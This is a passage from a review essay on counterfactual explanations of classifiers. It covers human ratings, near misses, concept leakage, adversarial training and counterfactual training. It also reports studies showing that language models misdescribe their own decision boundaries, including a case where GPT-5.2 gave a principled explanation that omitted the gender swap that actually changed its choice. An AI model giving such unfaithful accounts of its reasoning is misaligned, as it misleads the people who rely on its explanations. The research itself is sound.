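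The weakness may come partly from the ratings, because participants agreed little with one another and no score can match opinions that vary so much. All the counterfactuals also came from one method, which already tries to make changes small and typical, and most got similar average ratings. The scores might better distinguish a good method from a terrible one. But combining the scores didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations to predict how satisfied people were with the heart disease explanations. With the best type of model, the average combination explained about 7% of the variation in new cases, and the best combination explained 33%.

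People's ratings of an explanation's other qualities predict their satisfaction much better. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors were whether the changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to bring about the result. Without these two, the other five qualities still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Some of this is probably a halo effect, in which people who like an explanation rate it highly on everything.

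Complexity seemed almost unrelated to the other qualities, which Domnich and colleagues take as a sign that more detail doesn't necessarily put people off. But their complexity scale runs from "too simple" to "too complex", with the ideal in the middle. Satisfied people mostly gave ratings near the middle and dissatisfied people more often chose the extremes, a pattern that a correlation can miss because the two ends cancel out. It seems more likely that an explanation can have too few changes as well as too many. Domnich and colleagues also cite Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues, who found that people prefer explanations of everyday events that mention several causes. A counterfactual that changes one thing may therefore seem shallow even when it is correct.

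In the credit study by Choudhury and colleagues, people often passed over the closer of two counterfactuals, and they chose the one with fewer changes in only about 69% of cases. People may still like the counterfactual form, since Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones (an average of 27.8 points versus 22.8), with plain descriptions in between. This supports saying what would have changed the decision, but it doesn't show how small the change should be.

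### Purpose, knowledge and named features

Most of these results could be true together if people need different things for different tasks. Someone repairing a badly drawn 5 wants it to be unmistakable, so she makes it more typical. Someone trying to improve an alien's diet needs to know what to do next, and a small step from her last attempt is easy to follow. Rabold and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they kept the explanations the same and changed only the purpose, and near misses went from third place to first. Their evidence is limited to ratings, and the other experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered.

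Prior knowledge probably matters too. The students in Dublin knew what a 5 looks like and could move a bad one towards a good one. The alien keepers had no typical diet in mind, so a realistic counterfactual had nothing to match. Domnich and colleagues found that people with a medical background or experience of machine learning gave different patterns of ratings, although these were two of six characteristics they tested. But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Rabold and colleagues' participants knew what a grandfather is and still rated the near miss best for showing what the concept excludes. A direct test would let some players study typical alien diets before the game and check whether the closest counterfactuals lost their advantage.

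The materials also differ in whether people and the program count changes the same way. In the alien game, one more leaf of plant 4 is one small change for both the player and the decision tree. With digits, the algorithms count pixels, while people think in strokes. The birds fall in between, and learners did best with them when the patches showed parts they could name and compare.

Shared units may be necessary for learning from a small change, but they don't make people want the smallest one. Every feature in the loan applications and heart disease cases had a name, yet the size of the change poorly predicted what people thought of the explanations. It was related to some of the ratings for mushrooms, but we can't be sure whether people wanted smaller or larger changes.

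## Do shared, named features remove the mismatch?

One way to get people and classifiers to count changes alike is to build the classifier from features that people have names for. The best case is a classifier made of readable rules, since the rules are written in the same words the person uses.

### A near miss from a rule

Rabold and colleagues designed their algorithm, GeNME, for classifiers of this kind. In their example, the rule is that A is B's grandfather if A is male, A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B. GeNME explains why Ian is Kate's grandfather like this:

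1. It fills in the rule with the people who make it true. Ian is male, Ian is a parent of Tom, and Tom is a parent of Kate.
2. It swaps a word in the rule for its opposite, so that "male" becomes "female".
3. It lists the candidates, which are all the pairs of people for whom "grandfather" is false. The family has ten members, who form 100 ordered pairs (counting each person with themselves). Four of these are a real grandfather and grandchild, which leaves 96.
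4. It looks for candidates who satisfy the new rule, replacing as few of the three people as possible. Replacing only Ian is enough, because Jodie is female and a parent of Tom, who is a parent of Kate.

Rabold and colleagues define the degree of a near miss as the number of people replaced. Jodie's degree is 1, the lowest possible. Kate's other grandmother, Lynn, has a degree of 2, because her link to Kate runs through Charlie instead of Tom. Most people would probably say that Lynn is as close to being Kate's grandfather as Jodie is, so even here the program's count doesn't quite match human judgment.

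This explanation can't misdescribe the classifier, because the rule is the classifier. But a person has to tell GeNME which words are opposites. The program could negate a word instead, but Rabold and colleagues consider that too vague for many subjects, since something that isn't large could be small or medium.

The user also decides which replacements belong together. In the family example, "male" can change to "female" on its own, but "parent" can change to "child" only in both places at once. The nearest result of the second swap is Ian's grandson Mat, with a degree of 2. If the user let GeNME change one "parent" at a time, it would also find Mat as Kate's brother, because he is male and a child of Kate's parent Tom. That replaces only Ian, so a brother would be as near a miss as a grandmother. The rule doesn't specify whether changing "parent" twice makes one difference or two. Winston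 made the same kind of judgement by hand when he counted two new links between the pillars as one difference.

For the arch, the user pairs "meets" with "does not meet", and GeNME returns a structure whose pillars touch, as in Winston's lesson. In a third example, a rule marks a file as deletable if its folder also contains a newer file of the same type. Swapping "older" for "newer" turned 68 of the 80 candidate files into near misses. Only one of them had a degree of 1, so most of the narrowing came from the measure of distance.

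### Adding named concepts to an image generator

Few image classifiers consist of readable rules, but researchers can give a network a layer of named features. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer learns from people's labels to predict concepts such as "black wings", and the rest of the network classifies the image from those predictions. This is one way to get the meaningful internal features that Browne and Swift wanted.

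Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, put a concept layer inside the network that removes noise in a diffusion model. Their method, C-VCE, trains the network to remove noise from portraits and predict labels such as "smiling" and "young" at the same time. To make a counterfactual, the algorithm adds noise to an encoded portrait and overrides the concept layer, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1. The network then removes the noise.

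At each step the network makes two predictions of the noise, one with the changed concepts c′ and one with the concepts it detects itself. The algorithm exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\epsilon^{(w)}=\epsilon(z_t,c')+w\,\bigl[\epsilon(z_t,c')-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here z_t is the noisy code, ∅ means that nobody has overridden the concepts, and w is 3 in the main tests. A mask M then limits the edit to the places that most affect the target concept:

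$$\hat\epsilon=M\odot\epsilon^{(w)}+(1-M)\odot\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

M is 1 inside the edited region and 0 outside it, and x is the code of the original portrait. The fraction is the exact noise that separates z_t from x, so removing it moves everything outside the edited region back towards the original.

Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a diffusion method without a concept layer, on making CelebA faces smile. C-VCE flipped slightly fewer labels (97.9% against 99.8%), but its L1 changes were 31% smaller. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's, and the two methods' realism scores were almost the same.

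In these tests the label to be flipped was itself one of the named concepts, so the edits show what the network generates when someone switches "smiling" on, but not which concepts some other decision depends on. A loan counterfactual does show this when it names income.

In a harder test, both methods had to add a beard to women, a very rare combination in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the label for 74.8% of the images, often by adding facial hair that looked wrong. C-VCE flipped it for only 1.3% and left most of the faces nearly unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues present this as respect for the correlations in the data, which is reasonable if the aim is a plausible portrait. But a near miss has to change one thing and keep the rest the same, and here the network has a named beard feature that rarely works on women. The training data contained hardly any of the near misses that would have separated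 "beard" from "man".

### When "beard" means more than a beard

A concept layer can predict its labels accurately and still carry other information, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, suppose a network must label portraits "man" or "woman" using a single concept, "beard". There are 100 men, 30 of them bearded, and 100 women. The concept layer gives bearded men a score of 0.98, clean-shaven men 0.02 and women 0.01.

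If any score above 0.5 counts as a beard, the layer correctly records whether each of the 200 people has one. Someone who knew only whether each person had a beard could label at most 130 of them correctly, by calling the bearded ones men and everyone else women. But the network's last stage uses the exact scores, and with a cut-off at 0.015 it labels all 200 correctly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as this surplus accuracy, which here is 100% minus 65%, or 35 percentage points.

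Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a more general definition. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's version of it and Y the label to be predicted, the concept leaks information about the task when

$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, knowing whether someone has a beard gives about 0.17 bits of information about the label, while the network's score gives a full bit. A concept can also leak information about another, for instance if the "beard" score reveals whether someone is wearing makeup.

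Leakage can bring back the problem that named features were meant to solve, by allowing adversarial examples that change concept scores instead of pixels. For a clean-shaven man, the smallest change that switches the label from "man" to "woman" is to lower his beard score from 0.02 to just under 0.015. In words, the explanation is that he would have been labelled a woman if he had slightly less beard, but he has no beard.

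It can also make corrections backfire. If a person corrects the clean-shaven man's score to exactly 0, the network labels him a woman. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that such corrections can reduce the accuracy of leaky models for this reason.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model perform worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. LF-CBM, an existing type of model, leaked strongly because its last stage used information about the class contained in the exact concept scores. The new type proposed in the paper showed no sign of leakage in these tests, so leakage isn't inevitable.

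C-VCE has features that could allow leakage. Its concept layer trains together with the rest of the network, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which joint training caused significant leakage even when the concepts were explicitly uncorrelated. Other connections also carry information around the concept layer to the part of the network that draws the image. A generator needs these connections because a list of words like "young" and "smiling" isn't enough to redraw a particular face, but they mean that the named concepts alone don't determine the result. Oueslati and colleagues' experiments don't measure leakage, so we can't tell how much C-VCE has.

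Espinosa Zarlenga thinks some leakage is harmless and even necessary. A list of concepts rarely covers everything a decision needs. If a network has to recognise reptiles and nobody has labelled "scales", it can be accurate only if information about scales gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the network to also predict well when a person sets all the concepts by hand, and reports that this can keep both accuracy and the ability to correct the model.

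That would fix the clean-shaven man's problem, but an explanation listing only concepts would still leave out whatever other information leaked. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. This seems too strong for a model whose last stage receives only yes-or-no concepts, an approach that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. A counterfactual in those concepts covers everything that stage depends on. In the example, restricting the last stage this way would lower accuracy from 100% to 65%.

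Even then, the word "beard" doesn't guarantee that the layer is detecting a beard. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work by Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues, who checked which pixels affected each concept score and found that a network can predict a concept accurately even when it relies on pixels outside the part of the image that shows it. For example, a beard detector trained on CelebA might respond partly to the width of the jaw and still be right nearly every time.

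### Language models and their own decisions

Language models take words as input, so nobody has to add a layer of names. They can also write the counterfactual themselves. A doctor could ask a model what would have to change about a patient for it to predict a low risk of heart disease, and it might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. She can check this by giving the same model the altered description in a new conversation.

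Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They built three tables small enough to contain every possible case. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked for a prediction on every row to map the model's whole decision boundary, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. They measured distance by dividing each feature's change by its range and averaging the results.

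When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that flipped their own decision, with an average validity of 97% on the income data. But they changed far too much. For a house that o3 had valued below $1.5 million, it often proposed the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. It gave this answer in 46% of cases where the target was a higher price. A reader would learn little from it about how o3 values houses, beyond the fact that it considers the largest one expensive.

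When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change and explained how they would measure it, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income data fell to 36%. The few valid answers were close to the true minimum, but mostly because the original case was already near the boundary. The table shows how often the seven models, on average, found a smallest change that worked:

| Data | Features | Cases | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
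|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | age, education | 1,920 | 8.5% | 18.1% |
| House prices | area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 | 0.04% | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 | 0.09% | 14.4% |

Across all three tables, the rate rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any of them. Asking for the smallest change didn't always help. On the income data, the larger of two DeepSeek-R1 models found the exact answer 19.7% of the time when asked for any counterfactual, but only 4.2% when asked for the smallest.

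Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was that the boundary might move with the wording of the question, leaving no fixed answer to find. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Its predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 wordings.

Trouble measuring distance may also explain part of the failure of the models without extended reasoning. When the researchers gave the models a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest, these models got between 58% and 72% right. The two DeepSeek-R1 models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%, but they still failed to find the smallest changes.

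The remaining explanation, and the most likely one, is that the models couldn't predict their own answers, though the evidence for it comes from one model and one table. In 30 reasoning transcripts from the larger DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no attempt to make such predictions. The model compared distances correctly but wrote about the classifier as if it were another program. When the researchers told it to predict its own answer for each candidate before choosing one, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid changes became slightly larger.

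### What newer tests add

Several studies from 2026 examined related abilities, some in much newer models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to make minimal edits to short texts so that their own decisions about those texts would flip. The models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 20% and 89%.

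These high rates don't contradict the failures on tables, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have flipped each text. In an example from the paper, the model rewrites a dull and predictable film as an engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising one. Changing "dull" alone might have been enough. Only about half of the largest models' edits touched words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

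Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the important words first and then change only those. The edits usually became smaller and matched people's choices better. The researchers say these edits flipped fewer decisions, but their averages show little or no loss. Decisions flipped 62% of the time with the basic instructions, 63% with the list of words, and 65% when the model could see its earlier answer. It's safer to conclude that the more human-looking edits were no better at flipping the models' decisions.

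Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Instead of asking for counterfactuals, they asked each model to explain its decision about a case. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a real neighbouring case that differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

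$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 9/30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about where the decisions change. A model's explanations of its own decisions also scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations written by models from other families that had given the same answer, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge.

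But in 5% to 15% of cases, every predictor was wrong even with the explanation. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The only difference between the two cases was the gender of the people in each position, which anybody could name, but the explanation didn't mention it.

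There is also evidence that models can describe a boundary well under some conditions. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points on a plane, asked it to label a grid of 400 more, and compared that map with the rule the model stated. On some tasks, the map and the rule both matched the data. This is easier than explaining a decision about a heart patient, though, because the model could infer the rule from the examples it was given.

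Training helps too. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on the results of thousands of experiments in which software edited a prompt and recorded whether the model's behaviour changed. The trained models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. But a different model trained on the same results did just as well, so the improvement didn't seem to come from the models having special access to their own workings. That test used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, which may be too small to show the advantage Mayne and colleagues found in larger models.

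Training a model to explain itself can also change the decisions being explained. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewarded explanations that matched decisions the model had made before training, but tested explanations against decisions the model made after training. If training moves the model's decision boundary, its explanations may accurately describe the old boundary rather than the current one.

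None of these newer studies prompts a recent model for the smallest change and checks the answer against a fully mapped boundary. Their results make it likely that today's models would do better than the seven from 2025, but don't show by how much.

One experiment by Karvonen and colleagues shows a different kind of mismatch. They asked Gemma 3 27B about some code that generates random numbers. When the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", it got the range of results wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but when they were named "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A person can see that this change is small, but a programmer would say it changes nothing, because the code does the same thing under either set of names. Like the number of pets on the loan form, an input's name is a feature we all have a word for and wouldn't expect to matter.

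### Checking instead of guessing

A model that can't predict where its decision changes can still find out by testing altered inputs. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. It remedies this by letting a model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer.

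Researchers had already been editing text by trial and error for years. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) presents MiCE, a method for explaining a separate text classifier. MiCE hides the words that most affect the classifier's decision, and an editing model fills the gaps, given the target label. If the label flips, MiCE hides fewer words on the next attempt, and if not, it hides more. This is the halving strategy that found the threshold on a line, applied to the share of words hidden.

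MiCE flipped every label in a test on film reviews, changing 17% of the words on average. It flipped 92% of the answers to multiple-choice reading questions, changing 33% of the words. A reviewer's opinion can show in many places, so even a well-targeted edit may have to change much of the review. Where the decision depends on one word, the result can be as clear as Winston's arch examples. In an example from Ross and colleagues, the question is where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is the drawer. Changing "clean" to "dirty" changes the answer to the laundry hamper, and removing "not" changes it to the bed.

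In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) present iFlip, a method that prompts a general language model for an edit and runs the classifier on the result. If the label hasn't changed, iFlip returns the edit with feedback and prompts the model to try again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to the classifier, or written criticism from the language model. The classifier being explained is a separate, smaller network, so iFlip doesn't test whether language models can explain their own predictions.

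The table shows how often the label flipped when a 7-billion-parameter model did the editing. The last two columns come from a dataset of sentence pairs, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first.

| Procedure | Film reviews | News topics | Editing the first sentence | Editing the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (FIZLE, an earlier method) | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
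| iFlip without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| iFlip, random words as feedback | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| iFlip, confidence as feedback | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| iFlip, written criticism as feedback | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement occurred without feedback, although Wang and colleagues emphasise its value. Pointing the editor to randomly chosen words worked about as well as giving it accurate information about the classifier. Trying again and checking each result seems to have mattered most. Stopping at the first success also mattered, because further edits sometimes changed the label back.

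Because iFlip stops at its first valid edit, it also never looks for a smaller one. With a 70-billion-parameter editor and written criticism, it raised the flip rate on news topics from 42% to 90%, but the edited articles were much less similar to the originals than FIZLE's (0.53 against 0.71, where 1 means the same meaning). A valid edit from iFlip shows one way to change the decision, but a smaller edit might also have worked.

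### Agreeing on words but not on sizes

Checking can locate a boundary, but it can't show which of two changes is smaller. That still depends on the scale, as it did for the two lenders who weighed income against years in a job. In the house-price data, adding a bedroom is nearly five times as large a change as adding 500 square feet under the distance measure that Mayne and colleagues used. An owner who could turn her study into a bedroom in a weekend would consider the bedroom the smaller change, even though "bedroom" means the same thing to her as it does in the model.

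Texts have the same problem. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a careful paraphrase can change every word and preserve the meaning. Adding "not" is then the smaller edit by number of words changed, but the larger one by change in meaning. People may use either measure, depending on whether they are proofreading the sentence or deciding whether to believe it.

Named features make a counterfactual much easier to check. If a language model's counterfactual is that one more bathroom would take the owner's house above $1.5 million, she can type in the new description and see whether it does. She can then try half the change, or one that would suit her better.

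## Can training bring a model's smallest changes closer to a person's?

An explanation method can make a counterfactual more realistic or easier to read, but it doesn't change the classifier. The bank with the odd rule, u + 100(u − v) ≥ 0.3, will still approve people for a tiny gap between their payslips and their tax returns, however it explains its decisions. The alternative is to train the classifier differently, so that the smallest change that flips its decision is one a person would also count as a change of class.

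### Training against the worst small change

The oldest way of doing this is adversarial training, which researchers developed as a defence against attacks. Ordinary training lowers the classifier's average error on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the error that remains after the worst permitted change to each example:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr]$$

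Here θ stands for the weights, L is the error on an input x with label y, and ε limits the size of the change δ. For each photograph of a dog, the algorithm looks for the change within the limit that most increases the error. It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered photograph "dog", and repeats this throughout training. Like the arches with red and blue tops in Winston's lesson, the altered photographs are positive examples that show the learner which differences don't matter.

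Adversarial training also made networks more sensitive to features that people notice, which the defence didn't require. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) looked at the gradient of the error, which shows how slightly changing each pixel affects the error. The gradient looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it picked out edges and other visible features. They then attacked the networks with a far higher limit on changes to the image than in training, for example an L2 distance of 40 instead of 1 for ImageNet photographs. Attacks on ordinary networks still produced images that looked like noisy originals, while attacks on adversarially trained networks gave the images features of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of that class. These images were close to readable counterfactuals,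 even though no generator was used to keep them realistic.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already reported signs of this. It penalised networks for having large gradients, and in a user study, attacks on these networks gave more interpretable images. It suggested that such attacks might serve as explanations. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found readable gradients in networks defended by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that the link also works in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, they trained networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the networks became harder to attack.

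*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that most of the evidence that these networks see the way people do consists of pictures that researchers found convincing. One of the few checks is the set of ratings given to Boreiko and colleagues' images, and those ratings were mixed.

### Why the gradients become readable

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposed that adversarial training moves the gradients closer to the data manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, turned a similar idea into a theorem. They split the gradient at a real example into a part that runs along the manifold and a part at right angles to it, and measured how much of the gradient points off the manifold:

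$$\frac{\|\nabla f-\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

They proved that, for very small random noise, this share equals the share of the classifier's response that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. A classifier that doesn't respond to changes leading away from real data must therefore have a gradient that points towards other real data.

The bank that records each income twice makes a good test, because its manifold is simply the line on which u equals v. Here are three rules that treat every real applicant alike, with the smallest change by L2 distance that would get someone with an income of 0.12 approved:

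| Rule | Gradient | Share pointing off the manifold | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + 100(u − v) ≥ 0.3 | (101, −100) | 99.998% | u up and v down by 0.0009 |
| u ≥ 0.3 | (1, 0) | 50% | u up by 0.18 |
| (u + v)/2 ≥ 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0% | u and v both up by 0.18 |

Ordinary training doesn't favour any of these rules, but adversarial training favours the average because it is the hardest to attack. To turn an approved applicant with an income of 0.5 into a refusal, an attacker needs an L2 change of only 0.0014 under the odd rule, 0.2 under the payslip rule and 0.28 under the average. Once the bank uses the average, a plain search for the nearest approval returns a realistic applicant without an added plausibility condition.

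A gradient can stay on the manifold and still be hard to read, because a photograph of a dog on grass can change realistically by getting different grass. Srinivas and colleagues separate the parts of an image that carry information about the label from the parts that don't. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradients highlight only the informative parts, and suggest that people find gradients meaningful when they do this.

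By the same argument, adversarial training can't be expected to stop a model from using shortcuts that predict the label. If apple photographs in a collection tend to carry a watermark, the watermark helps predict the label, and an ideal classifier for that collection would use it. The lettering that Boreiko and colleagues found in their "granny smith" images came from networks trained to resist attacks. Adversarial training had usefully made the shortcut visible, but the networks still relied on it.

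This training also moves networks only part of the way towards human classes. In Salvatore and colleagues' measurements, the classes of even the most resistant networks spanned far more dimensions than real photographs do. Tramèr and colleagues found that the training can also make networks miss small changes that matter to people.

### The price in accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that making a classifier resistant to attack can lower its accuracy, even with unlimited training data. In their example, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of d other features is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +η for one class and −η for the other.

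Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and η is 0.03. Each one is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The average is centered on +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The arithmetic is much the same as for the 10,000-pixel photograph.

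"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" shows that any classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary data can be right at most 19e of the time under this attack, so a classifier with 99% accuracy falls to 19% or less. The best defence is to rely on the single strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack. A person who could perceive only the strong feature would find that classifier easy to understand, but its error rate on ordinary data is 5%, compared with about 0.1% for the other classifier.

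Real datasets may differ from this example. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on a few handwritten digits, adversarial training made them more accurate on unaltered digits, probably because it stopped them from fitting chance patterns in the small sample. When they used all the data, it made the networks less accurate. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, well-matched and "excessive" robustness, which affect both accuracy and how the gradients look. So there may be a best amount of adversarial training, and more of it doesn't always bring a model closer to human perception.

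### Training on the model's own counterfactuals

Adversarial training was a defence that happened to improve explanations. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, made better explanations the goal. Their method generates counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning, and uses them to correct it:

1. The algorithm picks some training cases, a random target class for each, and a real member of that class.
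2. It searches for a counterfactual by gradient steps, in the usual way. If the target class becomes probable enough, the search has succeeded.
3. It also saves an early point on the way there, the last one at which no feature had changed by more than a small limit ε. This point serves as an adversarial example, which should keep its original label.
4. It updates the weights to classify the real data correctly, to resist the adversarial example, and to score the real member of the target class above the counterfactual. Then it starts again with new cases.

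The loss that it minimises is

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x,y)+\lambda_1\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y^+)-E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)\bigr]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{clf}}(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda_3 R$$

As in ECCCo, the energy E is the negative of the classifier's score for a class. Here x⁺ is the real member of the target class y⁺, x′ is the counterfactual, and R stops the energies from growing without limit. The new term, in square brackets, penalises the classifier when an artificial approval scores well compared with a real one.

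Write the bank's rule as u + k(u − v) ≥ 0.3, starting with k = 100, and suppose that training can change only k. The smallest change that gets our applicant approved opens a gap of about 0.0018 between her two incomes, whereas real approved applicants have no gap. Training lowers k because this reduces the counterfactual's score without changing theirs. The ordinary classification loss is unaffected, because k makes no difference to real applicants' scores. Training stops lowering k at −0.5, when the nearest counterfactual has no gap. The rule then uses the average of the two incomes, which is also the rule that adversarial training tends towards.

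A more realistic counterfactual would have been less useful for training. If a generator had produced it, the two incomes would have agreed from the start, leaving no gap to penalize. Altmeyer and colleagues found something similar when they compared search methods. Training worked best with ECCCo, which follows what the classifier has learned. With REVISE, which relies on a separate generator, the gains were smaller and plausibility sometimes got worse.

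The method can also protect features that people can't change. Suppose a refused applicant is 50 and the real approved applicant in the comparison is 35. Her counterfactual has to keep her age at 50, so the penalty would teach the classifier to associate approval with being younger, which would give age more weight. To prevent this, the algorithm also sets the approved applicant's age to 50 before comparing the two. For a linear classifier, and under some assumptions about the data, this provably makes the classifier less sensitive to the protected feature relative to the others. The classifier can still use a stand-in for age, such as length of employment.

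The experiments compared the method with ordinary training of the same kind of network on nine datasets. The table shows how much closer counterfactuals came to real members of the target class, how much smaller the required change became when some features were protected, and how often the search flipped the label when no features were protected. "None" means no statistically significant difference.

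| Data | Gain in plausibility | Saving in cost | Flip rate, new training | Flip rate, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic) | 58.9% | 43.0% | 100% | 51% |
| Separate clusters (synthetic) | 26.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Moons (synthetic) | 19.6% | 5.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters (synthetic) | none | 40.9% | 86% | 98% |
| California Housing | 10.7% | 44.2% | 100% | 100% |
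| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 66.0% | 94% | 100% |
| Credit-card default | 10.1% | −18.2% | 72% | 100% |
| Adult (census incomes) | none | none | 68% | 99% |
| MNIST digits | 6.4% | −35.1% | 100% | 100% |

The large gains in plausibility are all on synthetic data with simple shapes. On real data, the gains are about 10% at best. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that Adult didn't benefit because many of its columns contain categories, which made it hard to generate enough successful counterfactuals during training. A second measure, which compares whole sets of counterfactuals with sets of real cases, shows bigger improvements on most of the data, including 34% on Adult, but it is too noisy to be useful for the digits.

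The required changes grew larger for credit-card customers and for digits, probably because the training removed small changes that worked only by fooling the model. Turning a 9 into a convincing 7 takes a larger change than adding specks that fool a network. A loan applicant loses little when such a change stops working if she could never have made it honestly.

The comparisons include only counterfactuals that flipped the label, which matters where the flip rate fell. On the credit-card data, the new training is judged on 72% of cases and ordinary training on all of them, so the new training's results may leave out the hardest cases. Altmeyer and colleagues say that longer searches would find more counterfactuals that flip the label. The reduction for overlapping clusters is even less certain, because the flip rates there were only 34% and 56% with protected features.

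Training can also shrink the change needed to alter a classifier's decision without stopping the classifier from using the protected feature. On Give Me Some Credit, the required change shrank by 66%, but a measure of the network's sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. For credit-card customers, the sensitivity fell from 0.20 to zero and the required change grew.

Accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell noticeably. The networks also resisted attacks much better. Both results are encouraging, given the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their example. But nobody asked people whether the new counterfactuals made more sense to them.

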